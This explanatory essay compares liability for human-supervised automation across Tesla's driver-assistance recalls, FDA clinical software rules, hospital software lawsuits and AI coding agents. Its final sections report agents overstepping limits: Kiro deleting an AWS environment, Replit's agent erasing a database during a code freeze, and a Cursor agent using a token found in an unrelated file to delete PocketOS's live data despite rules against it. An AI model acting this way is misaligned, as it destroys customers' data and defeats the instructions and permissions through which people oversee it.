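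The file contains crashes but not the errors that drivers caught, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from it. It also can't show how many of these people would have looked away in an ordinary car. Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which airbags or similar devices went off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. Most of its competitors knew even less, since they waited for customers to report crashes. NHTSA therefore put little weight on comparing totals and relied on how the crashes happened. That seems enough to justify a software update. It is uncertain whether it would have been enough for a judge who had read the X-Car ruling, and no judge had to decide because Tesla issued a recall.

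### A recall that drivers could switch off

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but it wrote that the prominence and scope of Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was an over-the-air update. According to Tesla's description, quoted by Teslarati, it added extra checks when drivers used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, and eventual suspension for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update still let drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for.

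By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a visit to a garage rarely come close to that rate. But the figure only measures installations and, unlike a replacement wheel, a new alert works only if drivers respond to it.

In April 2024, on the day it closed its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars with the recall update, none with a reported injury. Owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problem, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall.

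Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the update failed, since no one would expect it to prevent every crash. NHTSA's tests are more troubling. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that with the cabin camera covered, testers could not find any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Making part of the update optional is hard to defend. If inattention is the defect, the drivers least likely to opt in are probably the ones who most need the fix.

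### Full Self-Driving and the driver who gets no warning

Most of the Autopilot drivers had time to react and did not use it. NHTSA's investigations of FSD focus more on drivers who may have been watching but had too little time or information to react.

One investigation concerns poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras, which glare, fog or dust can blind, so Tesla added software meant to detect when the cameras are impaired and alert the driver. NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026. It covers 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla started developing an improvement in June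 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, and has estimated that it might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. It asked how many seconds pass between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert, and the system switching off. It also asked for the miles Teslas have driven each month in each driving mode, which would supply the denominator missing from the Autopilot file. NHTSA also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla has removed radar from the system, so the document could be important if it shows that engineers knew what the cameras would miss.

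NHTSA opened the other investigation, into traffic violations, in October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of the incidents, the car went through a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. NHTSA accepts that a Level 2 driver remains fully responsible, but it is asking whether some of FSD's manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision" because they come without warning. In some cases the car stopped properly at a red light, which gave the driver little reason to keep a foot over the brake, and then drove off. Several incidents took place at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since addressed the problem there.

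Complaints in that file had risen to 62 by the time NHTSA demanded more information from Tesla in December 2025, according to Asianet Newsable. Tesla said in January that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to an extension memo from NHTSA (2026). Electrek counted a third federal inquiry in March, into how Tesla reports crashes. NHTSA has separately told Tesla that one FSD function could foreseeably encourage drowsy people to use the system, and asked how the function fits with the manual's requirement of constant attention.

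Neither FSD investigation appears to have produced a recall or a defect finding by early December 2026. In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of its questions about visibility (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

### Limits on roads and checks before sale

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, but can't order them. In 2017 it reported on the death of a driver in Williston, Florida, whose Tesla Model S, with Autopilot on, had driven under a lorry crossing the highway. It found that pressure on the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention, and asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to find better ways of sensing whether a driver is engaged. It also asked them to prevent drivers from using systems like Autopilot outside the conditions they were designed for.

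By 2020, when the NTSB reported on the crash that killed the Apple engineer Walter Huang, five of the six carmakers had replied and Tesla had not. The board then asked NHTSA to examine whether Autopilot's use on unsuitable roads and its foreseeable misuse created an unreasonable risk. It also asked NHTSA to develop standards for driver monitoring and make them compulsory. NHTSA took up the first request in its Autopilot investigation. The second would have been a bigger change, because American carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards, none of which then covered driver monitoring.

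UN Regulation 171 does roughly what the NTSB wanted. It has been in force since September 2024, and countries that apply it, including those of the European Union, approve a driver-assistance system before the maker can sell it. The system must monitor whether the driver's hands and eyes are engaged. If the driver looks away for about five seconds while the car is moving faster than walking pace, the car must warn them to look back, then escalate the warnings, and finally bring itself to a controlled stop if they still do not respond. The system must also lock out drivers who are inattentive for too long, at least until they restart the car. The maker must guard against foreseeable misuse, and its marketing must not mislead customers about what the system can do.

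Under these rules, an approval authority can refuse to approve a car because of poor driver monitoring, even if no one has crashed. A carmaker that breaks the rules may also face a presumption of defect under the EU's new product liability directive. The weakness of this approach is that the authority tests the monitor, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Compliance shows that the car will warn a driver who looks at a phone for too long, but not how many of the car's errors drivers will catch.

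### How engineers rate the driver's chances

Carmakers have to make some assumption about this long before a regulator asks. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, has engineers rate each hazard in three ways: how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how likely the driver or others are to avoid it. This last rating is called controllability. Together they determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing. For a potentially fatal hazard in an everyday situation, the result depends entirely on people:

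| Controllability | People expected to avoid harm | Implied miss rate | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | 1% or less | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | 1% to 10% | C |
| C3, difficult to control | Less than 90% | More than 10% | D |

Optimism about drivers therefore leads to a less demanding engineering process. Under the standard, engineers assume that the driver is licensed, fit to drive and law-abiding, but they are also supposed to consider foreseeable misuse, such as following too closely. Strictly, the standard covers only malfunctions. If the software runs as designed but fails to recognise a stop sign, a companion standard, ISO 21448, applies, and engineers still have to judge whether the driver would cope.

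A rating can rest on little evidence. The guidance in ISO 26262 accepts a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers cope as support for C2. If only 86% of all drivers could cope, 20 in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the test rules out only miss rates above about 14%. Showing C1 with the same confidence would take 299 successes in a row. People also tend to be more alert in a test than in everyday driving.

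Aircraft makers rate hazards in a similar way, and Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known example of a wrong assumption about how the human would respond. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail, based on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the airflow. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise a familiar problem and correct it within about four seconds, so it rated the hazard as fairly mild in normal flight. That rating made it easier to justify relying on one sensor.

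Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the unwanted nose-down movement but had not simulated the sensor failure behind it, which also shook the control column and produced conflicting airspeed and altitude warnings. Boeing had evidence that four seconds was too optimistic an assumption about pilots' response time. One of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, according to a 2020 report by a US House committee.

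After the first crash, the US aviation regulator reminded pilots of the correct procedure. The Ethiopian crew followed part of it and cut the power to the tail's motor, but they could not turn the tail by hand at that speed. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's mistakes. Even so, the US regulator required Boeing to change MCAS before the aircraft could carry passengers again in the United States. The system had to compare two sensors, activate only once per event and never overpower the pilots, and pilots needed new simulator training. These were professional crews with two people at the controls, so it would be surprising if regulators could safely assume that drivers would be more reliable.

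### The house in Katy

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove through the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police he had the self-driving software on, according to Fortune (2026). NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, one of nearly 50 into Teslas since 2016 (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). Prosecutors later charged the driver with manslaughter (Global News, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*, 2026).

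The car's data complicated his account. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he engaged FSD, then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause, so The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* goes too far in summarising this as a finding that the driver, not FSD, caused the crash.

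The override is still strong evidence for Tesla. Most of the case against Autopilot concerned drivers who did nothing while the car made a mistake, but here the driver apparently set the speed with the accelerator. Allowing an override is also normally a safety feature, since a driver may need to accelerate out of danger. Preventing it would create a different hazard, which the driver could reasonably call a defect.

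It doesn't entirely settle the matter, partly because the driver also told police that he had passed out. If he did, and his foot slumped onto the pedal, investigators will want to know what the cabin camera detected and whether the car could have recognised that nobody was supervising it. The Next Web reports a phone search that might suggest he pressed the pedal deliberately because he found FSD too timid. If so, the case for a defect is much weaker.

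For a recall, NHTSA would have to look beyond the Katy crash, because it can learn very little from one such case. It could ask how often drivers floor the accelerator with FSD engaged, whether some mistake it for the brake after a long time without using the pedals, and whether the car should ignore a fully pressed pedal when its cameras detect a house ahead. Under *Wheels*, a significant number of such crashes would count towards a defect even though every driver had pressed the pedal, unless Tesla could show that it had no reason to expect drivers to do so.

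## Clinical software and the requirement of independent review

Clinical decision support software can fall outside device regulation if a clinician is able to check it, whereas a carmaker can't avoid a recall just by pointing out that a driver was supposed to be watching. Congress created the software exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker can sell qualifying software without FDA clearance or approval.

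### The four criteria

The part of the exemption that covers decision support is section 520(o)(1)(E), which appears in the U.S. Code. The FDA divides it into four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system".
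2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes "enabling such health care professional to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not "rely primarily" on them when deciding about an individual patient.

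The first criterion concerns the kind of data, which has little to do with oversight. The FDA treats one blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that analyses scans is always a device, even though a radiologist can check a scan by eye. The third criterion keeps software for patients and their families under regulation, and the FDA interprets it as doing the same for software meant to replace or direct a clinician's judgment.

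Under the fourth criterion, a product's status depends on the clinician who oversees it. The wording concerns the product's purpose. A maker has to build something that a clinician can review, but Congress did not require evidence that clinicians do review it or limit how often the software may be wrong.

Congress gave the FDA a way to bring software back under regulation. Under section 520(o)(3), the agency can issue an order if it finds that using the software "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". It must first publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. Among other things, it must consider where clinicians will use the software and whether they have "a reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of its recommendations. These factors relate more closely to what happens in a hospital than the fourth criterion does.

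### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 final guidance on the criteria without asking for public comment. It reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), reports that the FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. The new text mentions AI only as one of several methods a maker might describe. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't explained how it will treat newer products such as medical chatbots for clinicians.

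The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA treated such software as a device, which seemed to oblige makers to offer a list of options even when only one treatment made sense. The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies, it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The antibiotic program from the first section is in this group. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* calls such software "non-device". That goes too far, because the FDA has only chosen not to enforce the requirements and, as Gonzalez and Newberger point out, could reverse that choice. The FDA also hasn't defined "clinically appropriate".

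A list of options has one advantage for oversight, which is that the clinician has to choose from it. The advantage is probably small when the software ranks the options by priority, as the FDA has allowed all along, because the clinician can take the top one.

The FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores. A program that predicts heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can now escape enforcement. It remains a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, which makes it time-critical. In 2022 the FDA excluded time-critical software under the third criterion. It now relies mainly on the fourth, and has moved its discussion of automation bias there too, reasoning that the bias gets worse in urgent situations. The new arrangement makes more sense but changes few outcomes. For example, a sepsis alarm is still a device. The FDA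 has not set a cutoff for what counts as time-critical. One of its examples of software that can escape enforcement predicts deaths within 90 days of a lung transplant, so it is unclear how the FDA would treat many predictions between 24 hours and 90 days.

Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. That citation is weak support for such an important claim, but there is better evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found automation bias among experts as well as novices.

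To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that a maker supply four kinds of information:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be;
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation;
- details about the individual patient, including any data that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

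The last item could prevent some accidents. In the earlier penicillin example, where nobody had recorded the patient's allergy, a message that the allergy field was empty would give the doctor a reason to ask.

These are recommendations, so a maker can use another approach that enables review. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the disclosure standards in the 2022 version were "virtually impossible to meet". The new version recommends a summary suited to the user and warns against information overload. That seems sensible, although a shorter summary gives a clinician who doubts the software less to check.

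### A kidney program and a mammogram program

Two of the FDA's examples show how much this information matters. One program lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. The other lists follow-up options after a patient's annual mammogram, using the radiologist's written findings rather than the image. Neither is for urgent decisions, and the FDA assumes that users of both have enough time and training. Both programs satisfy the first three criteria.

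| What the clinician can find out | Kidney program | Mammogram program |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient data it used | Clearly identified | Not adequately disclosed |
| What the recommendations rest on | Named practice guidelines, with the studies behind them | An algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, with too little detail about them |
| Why it made these recommendations | How the patient matches the guidelines, and which data are missing | No information on the key variables |
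| Status | Not a device | Device |

The mammogram program fails only the fourth criterion. A clinician can't tell whether the developers tested it on separate data, or whether the developers' patients resembled the clinician's own. If its maker published those details and showed which variables mattered for each patient, the program could become exempt from regulation even if its recommendations were no more accurate. The kidney program could apply its guidelines wrongly to one patient in 50 and still be exempt, because the clinician is expected to catch the errors.

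There is a reasonable case for this. A doctor who can see that the program has matched a patient to the wrong stage of disease is a much stronger safeguard than one who gets an unexplained answer. The arrangement also lets the FDA spend its time on products that nobody else can check. But it assumes that a clinician who can review a recommendation will do so.

A doctor may not have time to check software's recommendations even when none of the decisions is urgent. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day, the software makes two recommendations for each, and each recommendation takes three minutes to check. Checking them all would take two hours, which the doctor doesn't have, yet the maker can truthfully label the software as not time-critical. If the doctor checks a fifth of the recommendations and accepts the rest, they will miss about 80% of the wrong ones, unless something about those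 attracts attention. Trials of clinicians working with AI give better evidence than this hypothetical example.

Alerts create a similar problem. Greenberg and Ridgely (2011), in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, observed that many systems issued too many warnings about drug interactions, and that the excess tired physicians out and could make the systems less useful. Vendors may resist cutting the number because they fear lawsuits over a missing alert. A vendor can therefore protect itself by adding warnings that make the physicians supervising its software worse at spotting the important ones.

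The FDA says that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. It would be better to expect this testing routinely, and to include some wrong recommendations in it. If doctors accepted most of the wrong recommendations, the maker would have trouble arguing that its users do not rely primarily on the software.

### When a user's mistake is a device problem

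For products that remain devices, the FDA has a more realistic view of mistakes. Its 2016 guidance on human factors, the study of how people use equipment, defines "use error" as something a user does or fails to do that the maker did not expect, that leads to a result the user did not expect, and that causes or could cause harm. The definition excludes harm caused solely by device failure. The term describes an event without blaming the user. If nurses keep entering a dose in the wrong units, the FDA wants the maker to look first at the screen and only then at training and labels.

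The guidance recommends testing a finished device on at least 15 people from each group of users. That is enough to reveal many confusing screens but, like the carmakers' test on 20 drivers, it can miss less common mistakes. A mistake that 18% of users would make has about a 5% chance of not appearing in a group of 15 (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05), and rarer mistakes are more likely to be missed.

Incident reporting follows the same approach. Under the U.S. Code's *Records and reports on devices*, a manufacturer must report information that reasonably suggests its device "may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury". The FDA's regulation, 21 CFR Part 803, includes user error among the ways a device can contribute, alongside malfunction, poor design and labelling. A manufacturer therefore can't leave a death out of its reports just because a nurse pressed the wrong button. Reporting the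 death is not an admission of fault, and a court would not automatically treat a user error as a defect.

These duties apply only to devices. If clinicians repeatedly accept bad advice from exempt software, its maker has no duty under this law to tell the FDA. The agency needs evidence of serious harm to bring the software back under regulation, and the exemption removes one of the main ways it would get that evidence.

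### Lowe v. Cerner

A court has considered use error in hospital software that gave no advice. In April 2016 Michael Taylor, who was 25 and had sleep apnea, had his gall bladder removed at a hospital in Virginia. His surgeon, Alexandria Booth, wanted a machine to monitor his blood oxygen continuously and sound an alarm if it fell. She entered the order in software made by Cerner, choosing "daily" and "once" from two menus.

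She did not know that "once" triggered a default start time of 10:00 the next morning, which the hospital had chosen to suit its pharmacy. Cerner's order screen still displayed 4:34 p.m., and the hospital had no way to change that. A second screen showed the actual start time, but the order was the last of 30, and she would have had to scroll through several screens to see all the details. She approved the whole list at once. Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen that night. Booth found him unresponsive the next morning, and he has lasting brain damage.

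His grandmother settled with the hospital and Booth's employer and sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge ended the case, partly because her experts had not ruled out the surgeon, the nurses and the hospital as causes. Two of three appeal judges disagreed in the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022). Under Virginia law, an injury can have several causes. Cerner could escape liability by blaming someone else only if it proved that its own negligence had not contributed "in the slightest degree".

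The majority held that a jury could find two design defects: the misleading start time and the option to approve orders without seeing them. One expert had applied a usability protocol from a federal standards institute and found a "use-error root cause" in the screen's inadequate feedback about what the automation had done. Another relied on an industry standard of "forgiveness", under which software should help users avoid errors and recover from them. Cerner's software had a federal certificate for safety-enhanced design, but the majority did not treat this as a complete defence. Another hospital had complained in 2009 about an order that also slipped to the next day, and this was enough to support a claim that Cerner should have warned users.

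Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, pointed out that staff had used the software for six years without mishap and that the second screen was correct. Nurses had also failed to act on a separate request for the same monitoring from the anaesthetist, and had missed a routine check that morning. His point about the nurses is the strongest, because it makes it doubtful that they would have carried out Booth's order even with the right start time. The six years without mishap are less persuasive. A delayed order usually does no harm, so a hospital could have had many of them without anyone complaining.

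The opinion is hard to reconcile with the idea that a clinician's approval ends the maker's responsibility. Booth had the correct information available and the authority to change the order, yet the majority allowed a jury to consider whether the design had led her to sign without looking. The opinion is not binding precedent, and it decided only that a jury should hear the case.

### The clinician's duty and the learned intermediary

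A patient harmed by bad software advice will often sue the clinician first. Malpractice is a professional's failure to take the care a competent colleague would, and following a computer's advice is unlikely to excuse it. Greenberg and Ridgely warned that doctors may also increase their malpractice risk by switching off or dismissing alerts, even if most of the alerts are useless.

The maker may then try to rely on the learned-intermediary rule. Under this rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn by warning the prescriber, who is expected to weigh the risks for each patient. Reed Smith's *The Learned Intermediary Rule Preserving the Physician-Patient Relationship*, written by lawyers who defend manufacturers, reports support for the rule in every state, including 37 where the highest court or the legislature has adopted it.

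The rule also influenced the debate about regulation. In *CDS and the “Learned Intermediary”*, Hyman, a biomedical engineer, describes a proposal that software advising a doctor might need little regulation because the doctor makes the final decision. Hyman replies that the learned intermediary concept comes from liability law, not from science or medicine, and questions whether the doctor can do what the software did.

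*Skounakis v. Sotillo*, a New Jersey case, shows how awkwardly the rule fits. A doctor prescribed phendimetrazine and liothyronine to a woman who wanted to lose weight, and she died of a blocked coronary artery. Her husband sued the doctor and the company whose software had allegedly endorsed the combination. The trial court rejected his medical expert, a cardiologist, for not being a software expert. The appeals court reversed that decision in March 2018 (Weiss, *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?*, 2018). The cardiologist could say whether the drugs were appropriate without knowing how the program worked.

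This makes it easier to sue over decision support, because a claimant can challenge the recommendation without first analyzing the code. But the court did not decide how the doctor's role affected the company's liability. Weiss notes that only the doctor could prescribe the drugs, and that the label for liothyronine carried a prominent warning against this kind of combination. The ruling leaves open whether the learned-intermediary rule would protect the company if the software had told the doctor to read the label.

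The learned intermediary rule probably shouldn't apply here. It concerns warnings, and the main complaint is that the program recommended something dangerous. Under the Third Restatement, a warning doesn't replace a reasonable safer design, and removing one drug combination from a program must be fairly cheap. A drug company also leaves the choice of patient to the doctor, whereas decision support is meant to influence that choice. The rule also doesn't help much when the maker failed to inform the intermediary. In *Lowe*, the majority treated Booth as a user whom Cerner may have had a duty to warn.

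### Advice, products and who was meant to interpret it

American courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, especially when it only gives information or advice, according to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) reports that most decisions take this view but describes the question as far from settled. *Lowe* did not settle it. Boranian (2022), a defence lawyer, notes that nobody in the case seems to have disputed that the software was a product, perhaps because Virginia does not allow strict product liability and the claimant had to prove negligence anyway.

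The FDA's decision on whether to regulate a program could affect its maker's liability. *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* discusses whether mistakes involving regulated decision support will lead to strict liability instead of the negligence standards that usually apply to diagnosis and treatment. If courts follow the FDA's classification, exempt software will look more like professional advice. Its maker would then avoid both FDA review before sale and strict liability afterwards, because of a check that the clinician may never make.

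Something close to that happened in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in May 2023. Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic for heart tests after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic sent his measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result normal or abnormal. His heart ultrasound came back as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of a different congenital heart condition.

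HeartWise said it offered a screening program and left medical judgment to the clinic. A doctor at the clinic had reviewed the report but testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself before Sampson died. The court still rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise, because interpreting the tests was not HeartWise's job and Sampson's widow had not alleged that the program's design was negligent. HLC attributes the result partly to the software licence, which made the clinic responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses.

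Sampson had not signed that licence, but he had seen a brochure in which HeartWise promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The court allowed his widow's fraud claim to continue. So a maker whose contract makes the clinic responsible for diagnosis can still face a fraud claim over how it advertises diagnosis to patients.

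## Coding agents, approval prompts and user error

Like HeartWise, vendors of coding agents make the customer responsible for checking the output. But with coding agents, the person who loses most is often the customer who accepted those terms, which gives the vendor a much stronger position.

### Prompts, access rights and review

An approval prompt determines when an agent must stop and ask, while access rights determine what it can reach, such as files, servers and stored passwords. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* treats the two separately for the company's agent, Codex. By default, a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces, lets Codex write only in the developer's project folder and blocks internet access. Codex edits files and runs commands within those limits without asking, but needs approval to go outside them.

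Code review comes later. It can catch bad code, but not a command that has already run on a live system.

Kiro, the coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has an Autopilot mode and a Supervised mode. AWS's *Privacy and security* explains that these differ in "the review workflow, not the underlying permissions or access scope". Even in Supervised mode, Kiro writes its file changes to disk before asking the developer to accept or reject them. Rejecting the changes restores the old files, but it won't bring back a deleted database.

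Developers can also skip approval. Codex has a setting nicknamed "yolo" that turns off both the sandbox and the prompts, which OpenAI advises against. Another setting sends approval requests to a second AI agent. Anthropic has gone further by making auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, the default for Claude Code in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. In Manual mode, the prompt for a command can include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode, so a developer who is tired of prompts can stop them while answering one. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and does not replace review of sensitive operations.

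This means the vendor can't blame a developer for carelessly approving a command that never appeared on the screen, though the developer may have been careless in giving the agent access to a live database. The overseer's job becomes deciding in advance what the agent may access. Anthropic could reasonably reply that a model may catch more harmful commands than a person who is bored from clicking "yes" all afternoon. Whether it does depends on how often each misses a harmful command.

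### Three kinds of failure

In a mistaken approval, a person agrees to something harmful that the agent proposed. Amazon described a similar case after outages on its retail website in March 2026. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the company said one incident involved an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". If the engineer was allowed to make the change, tighter permissions might not have helped, but showing the age and source of the advice might have. The FDA recommends much the same for clinical software.

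An agent with excessive access can take an action that its permissions allow but nobody has approved, whereas an agent that breaches an instruction acts after someone has told it not to. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the agent, lost data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. An instruction typed into a chat influences what an agent does but doesn't prevent it from acting. Replit could have enforced the freeze by withholding access to the database.

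| Failure | The maker's best argument | The customer's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken approval | The developer saw the command and agreed to it | The prompt did not make clear what the command would do |
| Excessive access | The customer set the permissions | The safer setting was hard to find or was not the default |
| Breached instruction | Everyone knows that language models sometimes ignore instructions | So the maker should have used a technical limit |

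One incident can involve more than one of these, and people who disagree about the cause are often describing different parts of it.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's own AI tools had caused outages at AWS. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers let Amazon's Kiro agent make changes to an AWS system in mid-December 2025. Kiro's plan was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

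Amazon published a rebuttal, saying that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that AI's involvement was a coincidence, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

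The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times also reported that the tools had an operator's permissions and did not need a second person's approval. The clearest factual dispute is over whether another incident affected AWS. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

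Amazon then required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If the reviewer only approves the engineer's access, the agent may then use that access without anyone checking what it does.

### What "user error" assumes

The outage apparently resulted from both the permissions and the agent's decision to delete. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, and a more cautious agent would not have attempted it. "User error" accounts only for the permissions, so it seems to be an incomplete explanation. The appeal court held in *Lowe v. Cerner* that an injury can have several causes.

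Amazon's comparison with other tools has a similar weakness. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but the comparison doesn't establish that a person would have been as likely to. Suppose an engineer with too much access wrongly deletes a live system once in 100,000 tasks, and an agent with the same access does so once in 1,000. The agent then causes 100 times as many outages per task from the same misconfiguration. A maker with those figures should expect customers to get permissions wrong and design for it. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That addresses the right question, but measured error rates would be more persuasive.

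The engineer also needs to have had a fair chance to stop the deletion. According to The Decoder, Amazon said that Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action" by default. AWS's documentation from August 2026 supports this for commands, which need approval unless the developer has marked them as trusted, but not for most file changes. AWS's *Autopilot* describes a default mode in which Kiro can run commands and change code without approval at each step. The product may have changed since December 2025, so none of this establishes what the engineer saw. Neither public account states whether Kiro requested approval before deleting the environment. If it did and the engineer agreed, the approval was a mistake, and Amazon's description is fairer than if no prompt appeared.

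Those who blame Kiro have to make an assumption too, that deleting the environment was a bad choice given what Kiro could observe. Engineers often rebuild a cloud environment instead of repairing it, and that might have been sensible in a test system. If the outage was foreseeable to Kiro's maker, it was also foreseeable to the people who let Kiro work alone. They may have felt some pressure to use it, since Amazon had an internal goal of 80% weekly use of AI tools, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

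Amazon's explanation of the one retail incident that it accepted had involved AI seems better. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said publicly that AI was not the cause, and that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". This allows for both a mistake by the engineer and a shortcoming in the system, much as the FDA's term "use error" does for medical devices. Amazon has a commercial reason to be less willing to admit shortcomings in Kiro, which it sells to customers.

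### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. PocketOS's founder described the loss the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The two accounts agree on most of the events.

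The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when its credentials did not work. It found an access token, which functions like a password, in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway's servers a command to delete the storage volume that held the live data. The servers carried out the deletion in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, both Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps without a request. The agent therefore had too much access and also broke an instruction.

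Crane had created the token to manage web domains, did not know that it could delete anything, and wrote that Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab writes that such tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". If Abdelwahab is right, PocketOS misconfigured its access, which Amazon would presumably call user error, and Railway's design made that mistake easy to make.

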